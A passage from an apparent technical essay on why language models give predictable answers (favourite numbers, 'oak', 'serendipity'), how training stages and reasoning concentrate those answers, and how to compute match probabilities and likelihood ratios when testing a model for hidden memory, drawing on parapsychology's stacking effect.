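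Parapsychologists call this the stacking effect. Psi Encyclopedia's *Dealing with the Stacking Effect* illustrates it with three people who each guess which of two targets was selected. They have heard that earlier participants received the first target, so all three choose it. If they share one random target, there is a 1/2 chance that all three are right and a 1/2 chance that all three are wrong. If each has a separate random target, the chance that all three are right is 1/8.

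| Correct guesses | Probability with one shared target | Probability with separate targets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

The average is 1.5 correct guesses whether the targets are shared or separate, but extreme results are far more common with a shared target. Someone who used the probabilities for separate targets would underestimate the chance of three correct guesses by a factor of four.

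The same thing can happen on the scale of the Zenith experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the senders transmitted 75 symbols with two options each, that 15,000 listeners guessed at each symbol, and that 54% of them chose the same option each time. Depending on the target, either 8,100 or 6,900 listeners would be right, which is 600 more or fewer than the 7,500 expected by chance.

Over 75 symbols, these gains and losses would partly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of 600 × √75, or about 5,200. Even a mild shared preference could therefore make an excess of 4,658 an ordinary result, though it had looked like one in a quadrillion.

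Thomas Greville published a correction for the stacking effect in 1944. It takes the guesses as they are and works out how much the number of correct ones would vary across the targets that chance could have selected. In the simplest case, one target is drawn from K equally likely options and N people guess at it. If n_k of them choose option k, the variance of the number correct, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

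variance = (1/K) Σ n_k² − (N/K)².

The usual variance formula for N independent guesses among K options is N(1/K)(1 − 1/K). For the three people who all chose the first target, it gives 0.75, while the corrected formula gives 2.25. If the guesses are spread evenly over the options, the corrected variance is zero, because the same number of people will be right whichever target comes up. Sharing a target can therefore make the variance lower or higher, but Thouless and Brier noted in 1970 that Greville's method usually made results less significant in practice.

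Researchers can now do the same job by simulation. They keep the original answers, draw new random targets thousands of times by the original procedure, and count the correct answers each time. The smaller the share of simulated scores that equal or exceed the real score, the more surprising the real score is. Because the answers stay the same, the simulation includes any preferences the participants had, even ones nobody has identified.

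A cruder method, majority vote, counts only the most common guess for each target. This removes the dependence between guesses at the same target but discards the size of the majority. Psi Encyclopedia recommends avoiding the problem where possible by giving every guesser a separate random target.

All these methods rely on random targets, which keep the average score at chance whatever people prefer. If the person choosing the target shares the guesser's preferences, the average rises. Someone who guesses 7 when a stranger thinks of a digit will be right about 28% of the time, and correcting the variance won't bring that down to the 10% expected by chance. The secret-city test has this problem because the same model supplies both the hidden city and the answer that is supposed to reveal it.

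### People and models compared

People favour some choices strongly enough to produce false evidence of telepathy, but language models usually have stronger preferences. Coronado-Blázquez found that three models chose 7 about 80% of the time, nearly three times the 28.4% for people. However, the models were asked for a random number from 1 to 10, while people were asked for the first number from 0 to 9 that came to mind.

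Parikh made a broader comparison between the one-word census and the Battig–Montague category norms, an established collection of human answers that Van Overschelde and colleagues updated. The norms record the share of people who gave each answer first when listing members of a category. Twenty of the categories were also in the census.

The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first responses. An average of 4.8 answers per category had a share above 5% among people, compared with 2.8 among models.

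| Category and answer | People's first responses | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tree: oak | 31% | 95% |
| Fruit: orange | 14% | 0.4% |
| Vegetable: tomato | 11% | 0.2% |
| Occupation: doctor | 33% | 32% |
| Country: United States | 66% | 0.2% |

People and models both often chose oak, but the models hardly ever gave some of people's other common answers. Parikh points out that models may leave out tomato because it is botanically a fruit. That reason doesn't apply to orange, which appeared only 3 times in 828 answers.

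Occupation and country were the two exceptions to the overall result. The difference for occupation was negligible. For country, two thirds of the people named their own, the United States, while the models spread their answers across Japan, France, Canada and others. The participants were American undergraduates from around 2004, and a group from several countries would presumably have given more varied answers. A shared home country can make people predictable, just as similar training can make models predictable, so a human baseline also depends on who took part.

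The two procedures differed in ways that could affect the comparison. People listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used only the first, whereas each model gave a single word. Six prompts were worded differently in the norms, and for these Parikh used the norms' wording with the 44 models from the earlier census. The shared categories also tended to have more obvious answers than those in the census as a whole.

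Each person also contributed only one first response, while each model contributed up to eight. Parikh therefore repeated the comparison with one vote per model, its most common answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The gap remained, with the top answer taking 75% of the models' votes and 34% of people's. The models' votes were about as varied as an even split between 2.2 answers, compared with 8.9 for people.

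Models and people had the same favourite in only 5 of these 14 categories, although at least one person had also given 92% of the models' answers. Someone who guesses a model's favourite by asking friends will therefore often pick the wrong word, and will probably underestimate how many models share the right one.

The human norms also don't show how often one person would repeat an answer, which matters for a memory test. Each person answered once, so the norms show only how answers vary between people. A person asked to name a tree on two successive days might say "oak" both times from habit or because they remember saying it. A model in a fresh conversation with no memory feature can repeat an answer from habit but not from memory.

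## Where the concentration comes from

When a model keeps giving the same answer, the cause could be the model's own probabilities or the software that samples from them. Many services discard the least probable tokens before each draw (truncation), which makes common answers even more common. Counting answers can't separate the two effects. Ansari separated them by calculating the probabilities directly, which is possible when a developer has published a model's weights.

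### Calculating the probability of every number

Ansari asked models for a random integer between 1 and N, using five values of N from 5 to 100. For each integer n, the calculation was

P(n) = Σ_v [ Π_i P(v_i | prompt, v_1 … v_{i−1}) ] × P(stop | prompt, v).

Here, v is one way of writing the number in tokens. Ansari included two ways for each number, with and without a leading space, because models treat them as different tokens. The product is the probability that the model writes the tokens of v in order, and the final factor is the probability that it then stops.

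The stop factor matters because "17" starts with "1". Suppose that 40% of the time, a model begins its answer with a 1. After the 1, it stops a quarter of the time, and half of the time it writes a 7 and then stops. The answer 1 then has a probability of 10%, and 17 has a probability of 20%. Without the stop factor, the whole 40% would count towards 1.

Some models open with a word such as "Sure", so the probabilities of the integers can add up to less than 1. Ansari divided each one by their total and then measured how far the result was from an even spread, using the total variation distance:

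TV = ½ Σ_n |P(n) − 1/N|.

This is the share of probability that would have to move to other numbers to make every number equally likely. For the range 1 to 30, it runs from 0 for an even spread to about 0.967 for a model that always gives the same number.

The method has no sampling error, though it leaves out unusual spellings, such as 17 written as a separate 1 and 7 by a model that has a single token for it. As a check, Ansari also drew 5,000 replies from one small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model's most likely number had a calculated probability of 57.9% and made up 58.7% of the valid replies.

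### What tuning did to the numbers

Ansari tested 18 lines of models, and the base and tuned versions both gave usable answers in 15 of them. In the other three, either the developer had not published a base version or the tuned version rarely replied with a bare number.

A base model may not treat a request as something to answer, so Ansari showed it two completed examples first. The tuned models received an ordinary request, with their reply already begun as "Answer: ". Both versions therefore had to produce a number at the same point, although the different formats could still explain some of the difference in results.

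All 15 tuned models were less even than their base versions. These are five of the pairs, for numbers from 1 to 30:

| Model | Distance from even, base | Distance from even, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
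| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

In Gemma 3 4B, tuning raised the probability of 17 from 3.1%, slightly less than an even share, to 99.96%. But tuning does not generally teach models to say 17. It made the number more probable in ten of the 15 pairs and less probable in the other five. The most probable number was the same before and after tuning in only three pairs.

The tuned models were more alike in the numbers they avoided. When choosing from 1 to 100, base models typically gave multiples of 10 about as often as uniform random choice would, while tuned models almost never gave them. Base models already returned the lowest and highest numbers in a range only 30% to 60% as often as a number in between, on average, and tuned models typically returned them less than 0.1% as often.

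This partly fits Kubovy and Psotka's idea that people avoid endpoints, even numbers and midpoints. Most tuned models favoured odd numbers in the range 1 to 100, even after Ansari removed the endpoints, the multiples of 5 and each model's favourite. In smaller ranges, a third of the results favoured even numbers instead. The models hardly avoided midpoints, and between 1 and 5 their usual favourite was the midpoint, 3. Kubovy and Psotka's explanation also doesn't cover round numbers, which the tuned models strongly avoided. Ansari suggests that the tuning data may carry human habits, but could not test this because the data for these models is not public.

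Truncation had much less effect than tuning. A common form keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 95%. At a temperature of 1, this increased the distance from an even spread by a median of 0.035 and a maximum of 0.082. Tuning increased it by a median of 0.482.

Truncation mattered more in one case at a temperature of 0.7, where it raised the share of Qwen3-0.6B's favourite number from 58% to 80% on one computer but only to 68% on another, with the same weights and prompt. The two machines rounded numbers differently, and a tiny difference can decide whether an answer falls inside the cutoff. Rounding can also decide which of two nearly tied answers comes first. When Ansari had the software always take the most probable token, the favourite differed between machines in 8 of 125 comparisons. A baseline from one machine can therefore occasionally be wrong for another,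 even at a temperature of zero.

None of these models had more than 8 billion parameters, and Ansari used one main prompt in English. Companies do not release the full probabilities of their large commercial models, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation on them.

### From base model to assistant

Ansari's comparison covers all of tuning, which usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example requests with good replies and adjust its weights to make those replies more probable. In preference training, they use pairs of replies, after a person or another model has marked the better one in each pair. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

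A few developers publish a copy of their model after each stage. Parikh ran the one-word census on three such series, asking every copy each of the 96 questions 20 times. The figures below show how often a copy's answer matched the most common answer among the 105 models in the main census.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
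|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

In all three, the largest change came with supervised fine-tuning. The answers also became less varied. By Parikh's figures, the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B had about as much variety in a typical category as an even split between nine answers. That fell to the equivalent of about two and a half answers after supervised fine-tuning and about two by the end of training.

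Part of the jump may be unrelated to preferences, because a base model that does not answer the question scores as a mismatch. Parikh therefore compared the probabilities that the model gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the census favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with about 17% by chance.

For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after supervised fine-tuning, but the favourite's share of the probability among these candidates rose from 44% to 58%. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened the model's existing preferences more than it replaced them.

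Fortier, Chen and West (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. In controlled experiments, they found that fine-tuning data could reveal and amplify a model's tendency to converge on an answer but could not introduce it. Changing only the prompt also made base models converge much as tuned models do.

The word "serendipity" is harder to explain this way. Parikh asked each copy of OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word about 200 times. The base model never said "serendipity" in 199 tries, but it became the most common answer after supervised fine-tuning, at 14%. The base model's true rate could have been as high as about 1.5%. Even at that rate, fine-tuning must have made the word several times more likely.

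Parikh found a possible source in the fine-tuning data. "Serendipity" appears in only 395 of 2.15 million examples, but some examples show a simulated tool that returns random words, and it returns "serendipity" most often. This is a correlation, and it can't explain the 46% across all models in the census. Later training reduced the word's share to 2% in OLMo itself, and the smaller OLMo model never produced it at any stage.

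Nobody has established why models from different companies share so many favourites. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), whose claims about similar replies Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined, suggests that developers may use overlapping data or train on text that other models wrote. It leaves the question open because the companies do not disclose their training data.

### Why the most common word does not win

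To test whether base models simply favour the words they have seen most often, Parikh compared the census answers with a list of word frequencies. The models' favourite was the most frequent word among the answers in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as common as "carrot" in general text, but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked.

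Within a category, models tended to choose more common words more often, with an average correlation of 0.30. But if they had drawn from the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourite would have taken 12% of answers on average, rather than the 63% it took.

A base model is trained to predict the next token, so its answer to a request for a vegetable depends on how often words like "carrot" follow such requests in its training text. Recipes that mention potatoes have little bearing on that, even if they make "potato" more common overall. Quizzes, vocabulary lists and textbooks probably contain many such requests, and the people who write them have favourites too. This would explain why the base models rank so many of the census favourites first, although Parikh did not trace the rankings to particular texts.

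However, the models named oak about three times as often as the people in the category norms did, so copying people would not be enough to produce the concentration in the census. Something in training must make the favourites stronger.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the concentration comes partly from the people who rate replies. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge text as more truthful when it is easy to read. If raters give slightly higher marks to familiar replies, preference training will push the model towards such replies.

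Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an answer y, apart from noise, as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where r_true is how good the answer really is and π_ref(y) is its probability in the model before preference training, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. The number α sets how much raters care about typicality. If α is zero, they care only about quality.

Developers usually don't let the model chase rewards freely, because it could drift into strange or broken text. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training goal is then to maximize

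average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where π is the model in training and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its probabilities have moved from the starting ones. A smaller β means a weaker penalty. The best possible solution has a known form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β).

Putting the raters' reward into this formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

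If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose, hypothetically, that the probabilities start at 60% for Tokyo, 30% for Paris and 10% for Lisbon. If α is twice β, then γ is 3, and Tokyo rises to 89% while Lisbon falls to 0.4%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/3 would have the same effect. But here the change is in the weights, so sampling at temperature 1 still gives the sharpened probabilities.

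Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in real ratings using HelpSteer, a collection of replies that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether people rated the more typical reply as more helpful. *Verbalized Sampling* reports an α of 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, both clearly above zero.

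Two equally correct replies can still differ in quality, however. The one to which a base model assigns a higher probability may also be clearer or better organized, so some of the measured α could reflect a reasonable preference for better replies. The pairs were also full replies, and people may not have the same bias when judging a single word. If the bias is real, collecting more ratings will not remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that effects of this kind come from what raters like, so they do not average out as random errors would.

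The formula also can't explain why a model's favourite would change, because raising every probability to the same power widens the gaps between answers but keeps them in the same order. It therefore fits oak and hammer better than it fits Ansari's numbers, where 12 of 15 models changed their favourite. Many of those base models spread their probability almost evenly across the numbers. OLMo 2 7B gave its favourite, 19, a probability of 4.5%, compared with an even share of 3.3%. With a lead that small, supervised fine-tuning or a slight difference in reward could easily put another number ahead.

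### How reinforcement learning can settle on one answer

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show how much a slight difference in reward can do. They start from the same solution and compare any two answers, a and b:

log [π*(a) / π*(b)] = log [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / β.

Here, R is the reward. The gap in reward is divided by β, which is often a small number, and the result then acts on the logarithm of the probabilities. Suppose that Tokyo starts out twice as probable as Paris, that Paris earns 0.1 more reward, and that there are no other cities. The best solution then depends on β as follows:

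| β | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 0.144 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 79% |
| 0.01 | 99.99% |

The model mostly keeps its original preference for Tokyo when the penalty is strong, but it names Paris almost every time when the penalty is weak, even though the two rewards barely differ. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used penalty weight. At that weight, if two answers start out equally probable, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

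Small gaps like this can arise even when people would consider the answers equally good. Many developers score replies with a reward model, a program trained to predict human ratings. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each example and found that reward models matched the ratings less well where people's tastes differed, even though the replies were of similar overall quality. A reward model that scores one of two equally good cities slightly higher could produce a strong favourite.

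If the rewards are exactly equal, the last term in the formula disappears, and the two answers keep the ratio they had in the starting model, however strong or weak the penalty is. A model that starts out choosing oak 20 times as often as elm should end up doing the same.

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with full reward for either number. With the ordinary method, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers in all but one of the runs. In most of those runs, that number was 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

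The reward could not discourage this concentration, because it scored each answer separately. A model asked to answer at random gets full marks every time, even if it says "1" a thousand times in a row. A rater who sees only one reply naming oak also cannot penalize the repetition, because they don't know that every other reply names it too.

The model's answers became more concentrated in the experiment than the formula predicts, though. With equal rewards, 1 and 2 should have kept their original ratio, and neither should have disappeared. The learning process may be responsible, because whichever number the model gives more often also earns rewards more often, which can make it more common still. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the goal of maximizing average reward creates the pressure towards a few outcomes, and that the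 penalty only counteracts it.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same solution to argue instead that the penalty prevents mode collapse, since any answer with some probability in the starting model keeps some probability at the end. This is true, but the remaining probability can be too small to matter. An answer with one chance in 10⁴³ will never appear in a test, and two conversations with that model will match every time.

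### Fine-tuning or preference training

Researchers disagree about which training stage contributes most. Parikh's results suggest that it is supervised fine-tuning. In OLMo 3.1 32B, preference training raised the share of popular answers by 4 percentage points, and reinforcement learning lowered it by 1. But Parikh notes that Mingyi Liu's *The alignment tax* (2026) attributes most of the loss of variety to preference training. Fortier and colleagues trace the problem to the base model and think it becomes visible with fine-tuning.

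The studies measure different things, which may account for some of the disagreement. Liu measured how much a single model repeats itself, while Parikh mainly measured how often a model gives the same answers as other models. A model can become more repetitive without becoming more like the others, as with Claude Fable 5's repeated answer of "mango".

Fine-tuning also has the most variety to remove because it comes first. By the time preference training began, OLMo 3.1 32B was already down to the equivalent of two or three answers in a typical category, so even a strong push towards the most common answer could not have changed much. None of these comparisons shows what preference training would do to a model whose answers were still varied.

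The effect of supervised fine-tuning also depends on its examples. If q(y) is the share of examples that give answer y, training tries to minimize

−Σ_y q(y) log π(y),

which is lowest when the model's probabilities π equal the shares q. A model trained on examples that name oak 90% of the time should learn to say oak about 90% of the time. If the examples are evenly divided between ten trees, it should learn to vary its answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* accordingly finds that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to reduce variety. Models can start out either more or less varied than the training examples, and fine-tuning can bring them closer from either side.

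DeepSeek's models show how much these choices matter, since v3-0324 repeated itself far more than v3.2 despite their shared base model. A model's base is therefore a poor guide to how varied its answers will be. Training on other models' output also does not always make a model repetitive. DeepSeek trained v3-0324 on text from its reasoning model, R1, but v3.2 also has model-written reasoning in its ancestry, and it was the third most unconventional model in the census.

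### What happens when a model reasons first

Reasoning changes the probabilities again after training. In Parikh's comparison, 22 of 25 models gave more conventional answers with reasoning on. The average difference was 0.56 bits, which means other models gave the answers chosen with reasoning about one and a half times as often as those chosen without it.

A model that reasons draws a trace first and an answer second. If t stands for a trace, the overall probability of an answer a is

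P(a) = Σ_t P(t) × P(a | t).

Once a model has chosen "oak" in its trace, its answer is nearly certain to be oak, so most of the variety in answers has to come from differences between traces. A model that lists several options in its trace can easily end up choosing the most familiar one. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of naming Tokyo on each attempt, lists three cities independently, and picks Tokyo if it is on the list. It will answer Tokyo 94% of the time.

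This is only one possible explanation, and Parikh did not test it. Reasoning could also make a model less predictable, for example if the model works out a number from the digits of pi, as DeepSeek-R1 tried to do in some of its traces. The instruction may also matter. "Name a tree" gives a model no reason to avoid the obvious answer, while a request for a random number might lead it to reject 7 as too common.

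Ansari's calculations cannot settle the question, because they cover only immediate answers. With reasoning on, Qwen3-0.6B has a 99.97% chance of starting its reply with the marker that opens a reasoning trace, so it almost never starts with a number. Ansari therefore turned reasoning off for all the Qwen3 models, although it is on by default.

Parikh's comparison is limited because it used each service's default setting, and for most of the census there is no record of how much reasoning the models did. Its score measures agreement with other models, so it does not show how much more often a model that reasons will repeat its own answer.

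## How often independent answers match

An observer who has measured how often a model gives each answer can calculate how often two independent answers will match. In the invented example used earlier, the model answers Tokyo 60% of the time, Paris 30% and Lisbon 10%. Two separate conversations will both produce Tokyo 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), Paris 9% and Lisbon 1%, so the chance of a match is 46%.

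In general, if p_a is the probability of answer a, the match probability is

M = Σ_a p_a².

The 46% chance of a match applies before the observer has heard either answer. It is lower than the 60% chance of a match when the first answer is known to be Tokyo, because the first answer might instead be Paris or Lisbon, which the model is less likely to repeat.

### Why one in K is only a minimum

With K possible answers, it is tempting to put the chance of a match at 1/K. To see when that is right, write each probability as 1/K plus a deviation d_a. The deviations add up to zero, so squaring and summing gives

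M = 1/K + Σ_a d_a².

The last term can't be negative, so two answers from the same distribution match with probability at least 1/K. The probability is exactly 1/K only if every answer is equally likely. For the three cities, the minimum is 33% and the actual probability is 46%.

When the modal answer, the one given most often, has a large share, that share is enough for a good estimate of M, the probability that two independent answers match. If the share is m, and m is at least one half, then M lies between m² and m² + (1 − m)². The lower figure applies if the remaining answers almost never match each other, and the upper one if they are all the same. With oak at 95% of tree answers, two answers match between 90.25% and 90.5% of the time. At the median share of 71% in Bruckner's data, a model would match itself between 50% and 59% of the time.

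For the prompt "Pick a word", the less common answers add little to the match rate. The 816 answers in Parikh's census included "serendipity" 372 times, "apple" 44, "ephemeral" 30, "hello" 25 and "lantern" 24. The squares of these five shares add up to 21.4%, of which "serendipity" alone accounts for 20.8 percentage points. The other 117 words can add at most 0.8 points, because none of them appeared more than 24 times.

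The effective number of answers, 1/M, is the number of equally likely answers that would match as often as the real ones do. The 122 words in the census have an effective number of about 4.6, the three cities 2.2 and the trees 1.1. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) uses this quantity to predict how often sequences recur in text, replacing an uneven distribution with an even one that has the same sum of squared probabilities.

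Researchers also calculate effective numbers from entropy, the average surprisal of the answers. If the entropy is H bits, the effective number is 2^H. The earlier figures for the variety of OLMo 3.1 32B's answers were calculated this way. Entropy gives more weight to rare answers than match probability does. Suppose 95% of answers are oak and the remaining 5% are split equally among fifty other trees. The entropy formula gives about 1.5 effective answers, which would suggest a match probability of 67%, but the true figure is 90%. An entropy-based count can therefore make matches look rarer than they are, but never more common.

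### Two models or two prompts

If the answers come from two different distributions, with probabilities p_a and q_a, the match probability is

C = Σ_a p_a q_a.

The match rate between two different models can be much lower than 1/K, even when both are highly predictable. If Qwen3-Max always gives 42 when asked for a number from 1 to 100, as it did for Bruckner, it will match Claude Sonnet 5 only when Sonnet 5 gives 42. Sonnet 5 favours 47, so that could easily happen less than one time in a hundred.

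The same thing can happen with one model and two prompts. GPT-5.5's coin flips favoured tails in English (28 of 30) and heads in Chinese (23 of 30). Assuming the remaining answers were all the opposite side, two English flips would match about 88% of the time, but an English flip and a Chinese flip would match only about 27% of the time. Fair flips would match 50% of the time in both cases.

A predictable partner can also raise the match probability. Two independent answers from the model that names Tokyo 60% of the time match in 46% of pairs. If the second answer came from a model that always says Tokyo, 60% of pairs would match. So neither model's own match probability can be used as the probability that the two agree.

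*The Index of Coincidence*, an undated US Navy training paper on codebreaking, shows that C averages exactly 1/K over every possible way of reassigning one distribution's probabilities to the K options. So 1/K is the expected chance of a match if one model's favourites are unrelated to the other's. That is a poor assumption for trees or tools, because the census shows that models often share favourites.

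### What a pooled figure measures

The 21% for "pick a word" does not say how often any one model repeats its word. Parikh points out that pooling mixes the variation within each model with the variation between models. The US Navy paper has a formula for mixed texts that separates the two. If a share R of the answers comes from one model and the rest from another, the pooled match probability is

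M_pool = R² M₁ + 2R(1 − R) C + (1 − R)² M₂,

where M₁ and M₂ are the models' own match probabilities. Suppose one model always says "mango", another always says "apple", and each supplies half of the answers. The pooled match probability is 50%, although each model repeats itself every time and the two never agree.

With many models, the pooled match probability is approximately the chance that two randomly chosen models will agree. The average of the models' own match probabilities is at least this high, and higher whenever the models' answer probabilities differ. In the fruit category, apple at 83% and mango at about 13% give a pooled match probability of about 71%. This is probably too low for Claude Fable 5, which always answered "mango".

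The pooled figure may also be too high for a model with unusually varied answers, such as Phi-4, and the observer would then give a real match too little weight.

### What a match is worth as evidence

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a model with memory always repeats its first answer. A match then has probability 1 with memory and M without it, so the likelihood ratio is 1/M.

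For the tree prompt, this ratio is at most 1/0.9025, or about 1.11 to 1. The ratios from independent tests multiply, so matches on ten different prompts as predictable as this one favour memory by about 2.8 to 1.

Compare a test in which a random number generator picks a four-digit string. The observer gives the string to the model in one conversation and asks for it in another. Without any connection between the two, the chance of a match is

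C = Σ_a (1/10,000) × q_a = 1/10,000.

Here q_a is the model's probability of guessing string a. These probabilities add up to 1, so they drop out. Even a model that always guesses 1234 would be right once in 10,000 times. A single match therefore favours memory by 10,000 to 1, which is as strong as the evidence from about 90 matches on prompts like the one about trees. The roulette wheel in the Zenith broadcasts gave Goodfellow the same protection against predictable guesses.

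A likelihood ratio multiplies an observer's prior odds. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 100 that the model had memory would reach 2.8 to 100 after the ten predictable matches, still a probability of less than 3%. After one match on the four-digit string instead, the odds would be 100 to 1 in favour, or about 99%.

These ratios compare chance with any other explanation that would guarantee a match. If the string was still in the model's context, the model would repeat it as reliably as if it had hidden memory, so even a ratio of 10,000 to 1 can't distinguish between those two explanations.

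Real memory might also fail sometimes. Let r be the probability that the model retrieves its first answer, and suppose that it otherwise answers afresh. The likelihood ratios are then

match: r/M + (1 − r)
mismatch: 1 − r.

The ratio for a mismatch does not depend on M. If r is 90%, one mismatch cuts the odds of reliable memory by a factor of ten, whether the answer was a tree or a four-digit string. A match on the tree prompt raises those odds by only about 10% because the answers are so predictable, so it would take about 25 such matches to offset one mismatch.

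### Common and rare answers

The ratio 1/M is right for someone who learns only that two answers matched. An observer who also knows what the answer was should use its own probability. With memory, the model has to choose answer a once and then repeat it, which has a probability of p_a. Without memory, it has to choose the same answer twice, with a probability of p_a². The likelihood ratio is therefore

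p_a / p_a² = 1/p_a.

In the city example, a match on Tokyo favours memory by 1.7 to 1, a match on Paris by 3.3 to 1, and a match on Lisbon by 10 to 1. The ratio from 1/M, 2.2 to 1, lies within this range. An observer who used 2.2 for a Tokyo match but 10 for a Lisbon match would overstate the evidence overall, because they would raise the ratio for rare answers without lowering it for popular ones.

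A match on an answer with a surprisal of s bits multiplies the odds by 2^s. For a model that answered like the whole census, a match on "serendipity" would multiply them by 2.2 and a match on "lantern" by 34.

The probability of a chance match has to come from answers to the prompt used in the test. If a model names durian in 44% of its answers to "Name an unusual fruit", the rate across all models in the earlier census, a match on durian favors memory by only 2.3 to 1. Assigning strings at random doesn't completely remove the problem. If the generator picks 1234, and the model guesses 1234 in 5% of conversations where it has no string to remember, a match favors memory by 20 to 1 instead of 10,000 to 1. The generator picks such strings rarely enough that the average chance of a match stays at one in 10,000.

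Very large ratios also require a lot of data. If an answer never appears in N baseline conversations, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is roughly 3/N. With 100 conversations, that limit is about 3%, so a match on the answer supports a ratio of only about 33 to 1, however surprising it seems.

### Estimating the match probability

In practice, an observer has counts instead of probabilities. If answer a appears n_a times among N answers, its share is n_a/N. Adding up the squared shares overestimates the match probability M by (1 − M)/N on average, because the calculation also compares each answer with itself, which always gives a match.

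The remedy is to compare only different answers:

M̂ = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

This is the share of matching pairs among all pairs of answers, with no answer paired with itself. Its average value equals M, so it is unbiased. When GPT-5.5 was asked in English for a random city 30 times, the counts were 9, 8, 6, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Adding the squared shares gives 21.3%, while the unbiased formula gives 162/870, or 18.6%. For eight answers that were all different, adding the squared shares would give 12.5%, while the unbiased estimate would be zero.

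For two different models, no correction is necessary because every pair contains one answer from each model, so no answer is compared with itself. If the second model gave answer a in m_a of L tries, the estimate is Σ n_a m_a / (N × L).

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a small sample. Its variance is

Var(M̂) = 2 / [N(N − 1)] × [2(N − 2)(Σ p_a³ − M²) + M − M²].

The table applies this formula to the three-city example, where the true match probability is 46%. The last column shows the result of treating every pair as a separate piece of evidence.

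| Answers | Pairs | Standard deviation of the estimate | If pairs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 15 points | 9 points |
| 30 | 435 | 7 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 4,950 | 3.7 points | 0.7 points |
| 400 | 79,800 | 1.8 points | 0.2 points |

Thirty answers make 435 pairs, but each answer appears in 29 of them, so changing one answer to "Tokyo" can affect 29 comparisons at once. Treating the pairs as independent makes the estimated match rate look far more precise than it is, and the error gets worse as the sample grows.

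The variance formula requires the true probabilities, which the observer doesn't have. *Unbiased estimation of sampling variance for Simpson's diversity index* (Tiffeau-Mayer, 2023) gives an unbiased way to estimate the variance from the counts. Ecologists need this because they use the same sum of squares to measure species diversity. In the paper's numerical tests, the new estimator did much better than existing methods in small samples.

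No formula can help much when all the answers are the same. If a model says "mango" in all eight tries, all 28 pairs of answers match, so the estimate is 100%. But the model's true chance of saying "mango" could still be as low as 70%, in which case its match probability would be at most 58%.

### Why ten runs of one prompt are not ten tests

Repeated matches on the tree prompt share that prompt, and often a first answer, even when nothing passes between the fresh conversations. Multiplying the ratios from ten repeats can therefore overstate the evidence.

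Suppose a model always gives the same answer to half of the prompts in a large collection and never repeats an answer on the other half, so the average match probability is 50%. If an observer picks ten prompts at random and tests each once, the chance of ten matches without memory is 1 in 1,024. If the observer picks one prompt at random and tests it ten times, the chance is 1 in 2, because the first match guarantees the other nine, which therefore add no further evidence.

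Measuring the baseline for the chosen prompt would solve this problem by showing the observer which kind of prompt it was, but a baseline averaged over many prompts would not show this.

A shared first answer causes a further error, which is the stacking effect again. Suppose the observer asks the three-city model for a city once, then opens ten new conversations and compares each answer with the first. Multiplying ten match probabilities gives 0.46¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,400. But if the first answer is Tokyo, every later conversation has a 60% chance of matching it. The correct calculation is

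Σ_a p_a¹¹ ≈ 0.0036,

or about 1 in 280. The evidence is more than eight times weaker than it looks.

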